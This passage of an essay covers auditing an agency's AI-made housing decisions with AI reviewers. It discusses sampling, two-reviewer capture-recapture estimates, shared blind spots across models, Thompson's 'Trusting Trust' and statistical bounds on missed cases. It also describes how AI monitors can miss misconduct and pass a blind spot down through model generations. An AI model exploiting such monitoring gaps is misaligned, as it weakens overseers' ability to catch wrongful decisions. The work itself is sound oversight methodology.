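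People should also read a random sample of the reviewer's verdicts. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) did this with 150 of an AI judge's assessments and confirmed 89.3 per cent. To count misses, the sample has to include enough records in which the reviewer found no problem. The readers shouldn't know the reviewer's verdict. *Transect* (2026) points out that AI assistance leaves evaluators a lot of freedom in interpreting transcripts. An agency could keep rewording its question until the number of wrongful refusals looked small. The custodians should therefore settle the instructions and anchor them before the review.

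A second reviewer, developed independently of the first, can reveal what the first missed. Suppose the first finds 500 bad cases, the second finds 400, and 200 are on both lists. The second found 40 per cent of the first's cases, so if the two work independently, it probably found about 40 per cent of all bad cases. If 400 is 40 per cent, the total is about 1,000. Together they found 700, so both missed about 300.

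If both reviewers tend to miss the same cases, the calculation underestimates the total. With 360 cases on both lists, the same method gives a total of about 556, of which the reviewers have found 540. Only 16 would seem to remain, even if the true total were still 1,000.

Models from different makers share errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a best balanced accuracy of 90.9 per cent (the average of accuracy on successful runs and on failed runs), but some runs misled at least four of the five judging methods it analysed. *Taxi* (2026), which tested agents on reported security flaws, also found errors common to several models. The models investigated in similar ways even when they disagreed. In one case Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but one called the flaw real and the other called it a false alarm. People should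 read disputed cases first, but they can't assume the undisputed verdicts are right.

### Trusting trust

If a second reviewer checks the first, someone still has to check the second. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the same problem for ordinary software in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates readable source code into a form that computers can run. A doctored compiler can put a hidden weakness into other programs and doctor every new version of itself. The source code looks clean, so nobody can find the weakness by reading it.

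AI developers use existing models to write training text, grade answers and test successors. A tendency to overlook one kind of misconduct could pass down this way, with each generation approving the next.

David A. Wheeler worked out an answer for compilers, called diverse double-compiling:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler of independent origin.
2. Use the result to translate the same source code again.
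3. Compare the final file, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler contains no trap and the process always gives the same output, the two files are identical. Any difference needs an explanation. The second compiler can have other faults, as long as it translates this source code correctly and doesn't contain the same trap.

AI reviewers can't pass such a test, because no source code determines what a model should conclude about a refusal. Honest reviewers will disagree about many cases, and agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out bias.

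The method does work for questions with a single right answer. Once somebody knows about the swapped dates, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the date on every application form with the date in the database query. Two programmers can write that code separately, and their lists of mismatches must be identical. AI reviewers are better used to discover that dates are a problem.

### What a clean sample proves

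Suppose an AI reviewer examines a million records and flags 2,000. People check the flags and find that 500 are correct. They then read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged records and find no misses.

That sounds reassuring, but 998,000 records have no flag. If a share p of them are missed cases, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none is

(1 − p)^3000

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, so at 95 per cent confidence, up to about 1,000 cases may remain. The reviewer found 500 cases, which could be as few as a third of a possible 1,500.

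Larger samples allow a stronger claim, if they also turn out clean:

| Clean sample | Cases that may remain | Share found is at least | Reading time at two minutes a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 33% | 100 hours |
| 12,000 | about 250 | 67% | 400 hours |
| 54,000 | about 55 | 90% | 1,800 hours |

The larger samples may well contain missed cases. If one unflagged record in 2,000 is a missed case, a sample of 12,000 will contain about six, and the readers can then estimate how many remain. The table's figures also depend on people recognising every case they read. If they overlook one in five, the first sample is consistent with up to about 1,250 remaining cases, and the share of cases found could be as low as 29 per cent.

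Narrowing the question greatly reduces the reading. An applicant can lose a flat over somebody else's debts only if the agent refused the application, so reviewers need to sample only refusals. If 30,000 of the agency's 150,000 cases were refusals, finding no such mistakes in a sample of 3,000 unflagged refusals would limit the number missed to about 30.

### Why a later reviewer may do better

The reviewer in 2050 should have better tools than anyone in 2035. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on labelled runs and report that it located mistakes better than leading models many times its size. Such labels accumulate in an archive whenever a court overturns a decision or the agency admits an error. The reviewer may also be able to test a suspicion on the archived model. None of this replaces missing context, such as a staff custom that nobody wrote down.

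A later reviewer may also have no stake in the original decision. The 2035 agent had a reason to close cases quickly, and its managers had a reason to believe it worked. A model that first runs fifteen years later has neither reason, but the people who choose and instruct it may still have an interest in the result. The agency's successor could owe compensation, or the model could come from the company that supplied the original agent. The custodians should choose the reviewers, include at least one from an unrelated developer, and let the tenants' association add its own questions.

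Archivists should store each AI reviewer's exact version, instructions, flags and sample lists with the archive. If a better model in 2060 finds refusals that the 2050 review missed, people can work out which earlier conclusions those refusals affect.
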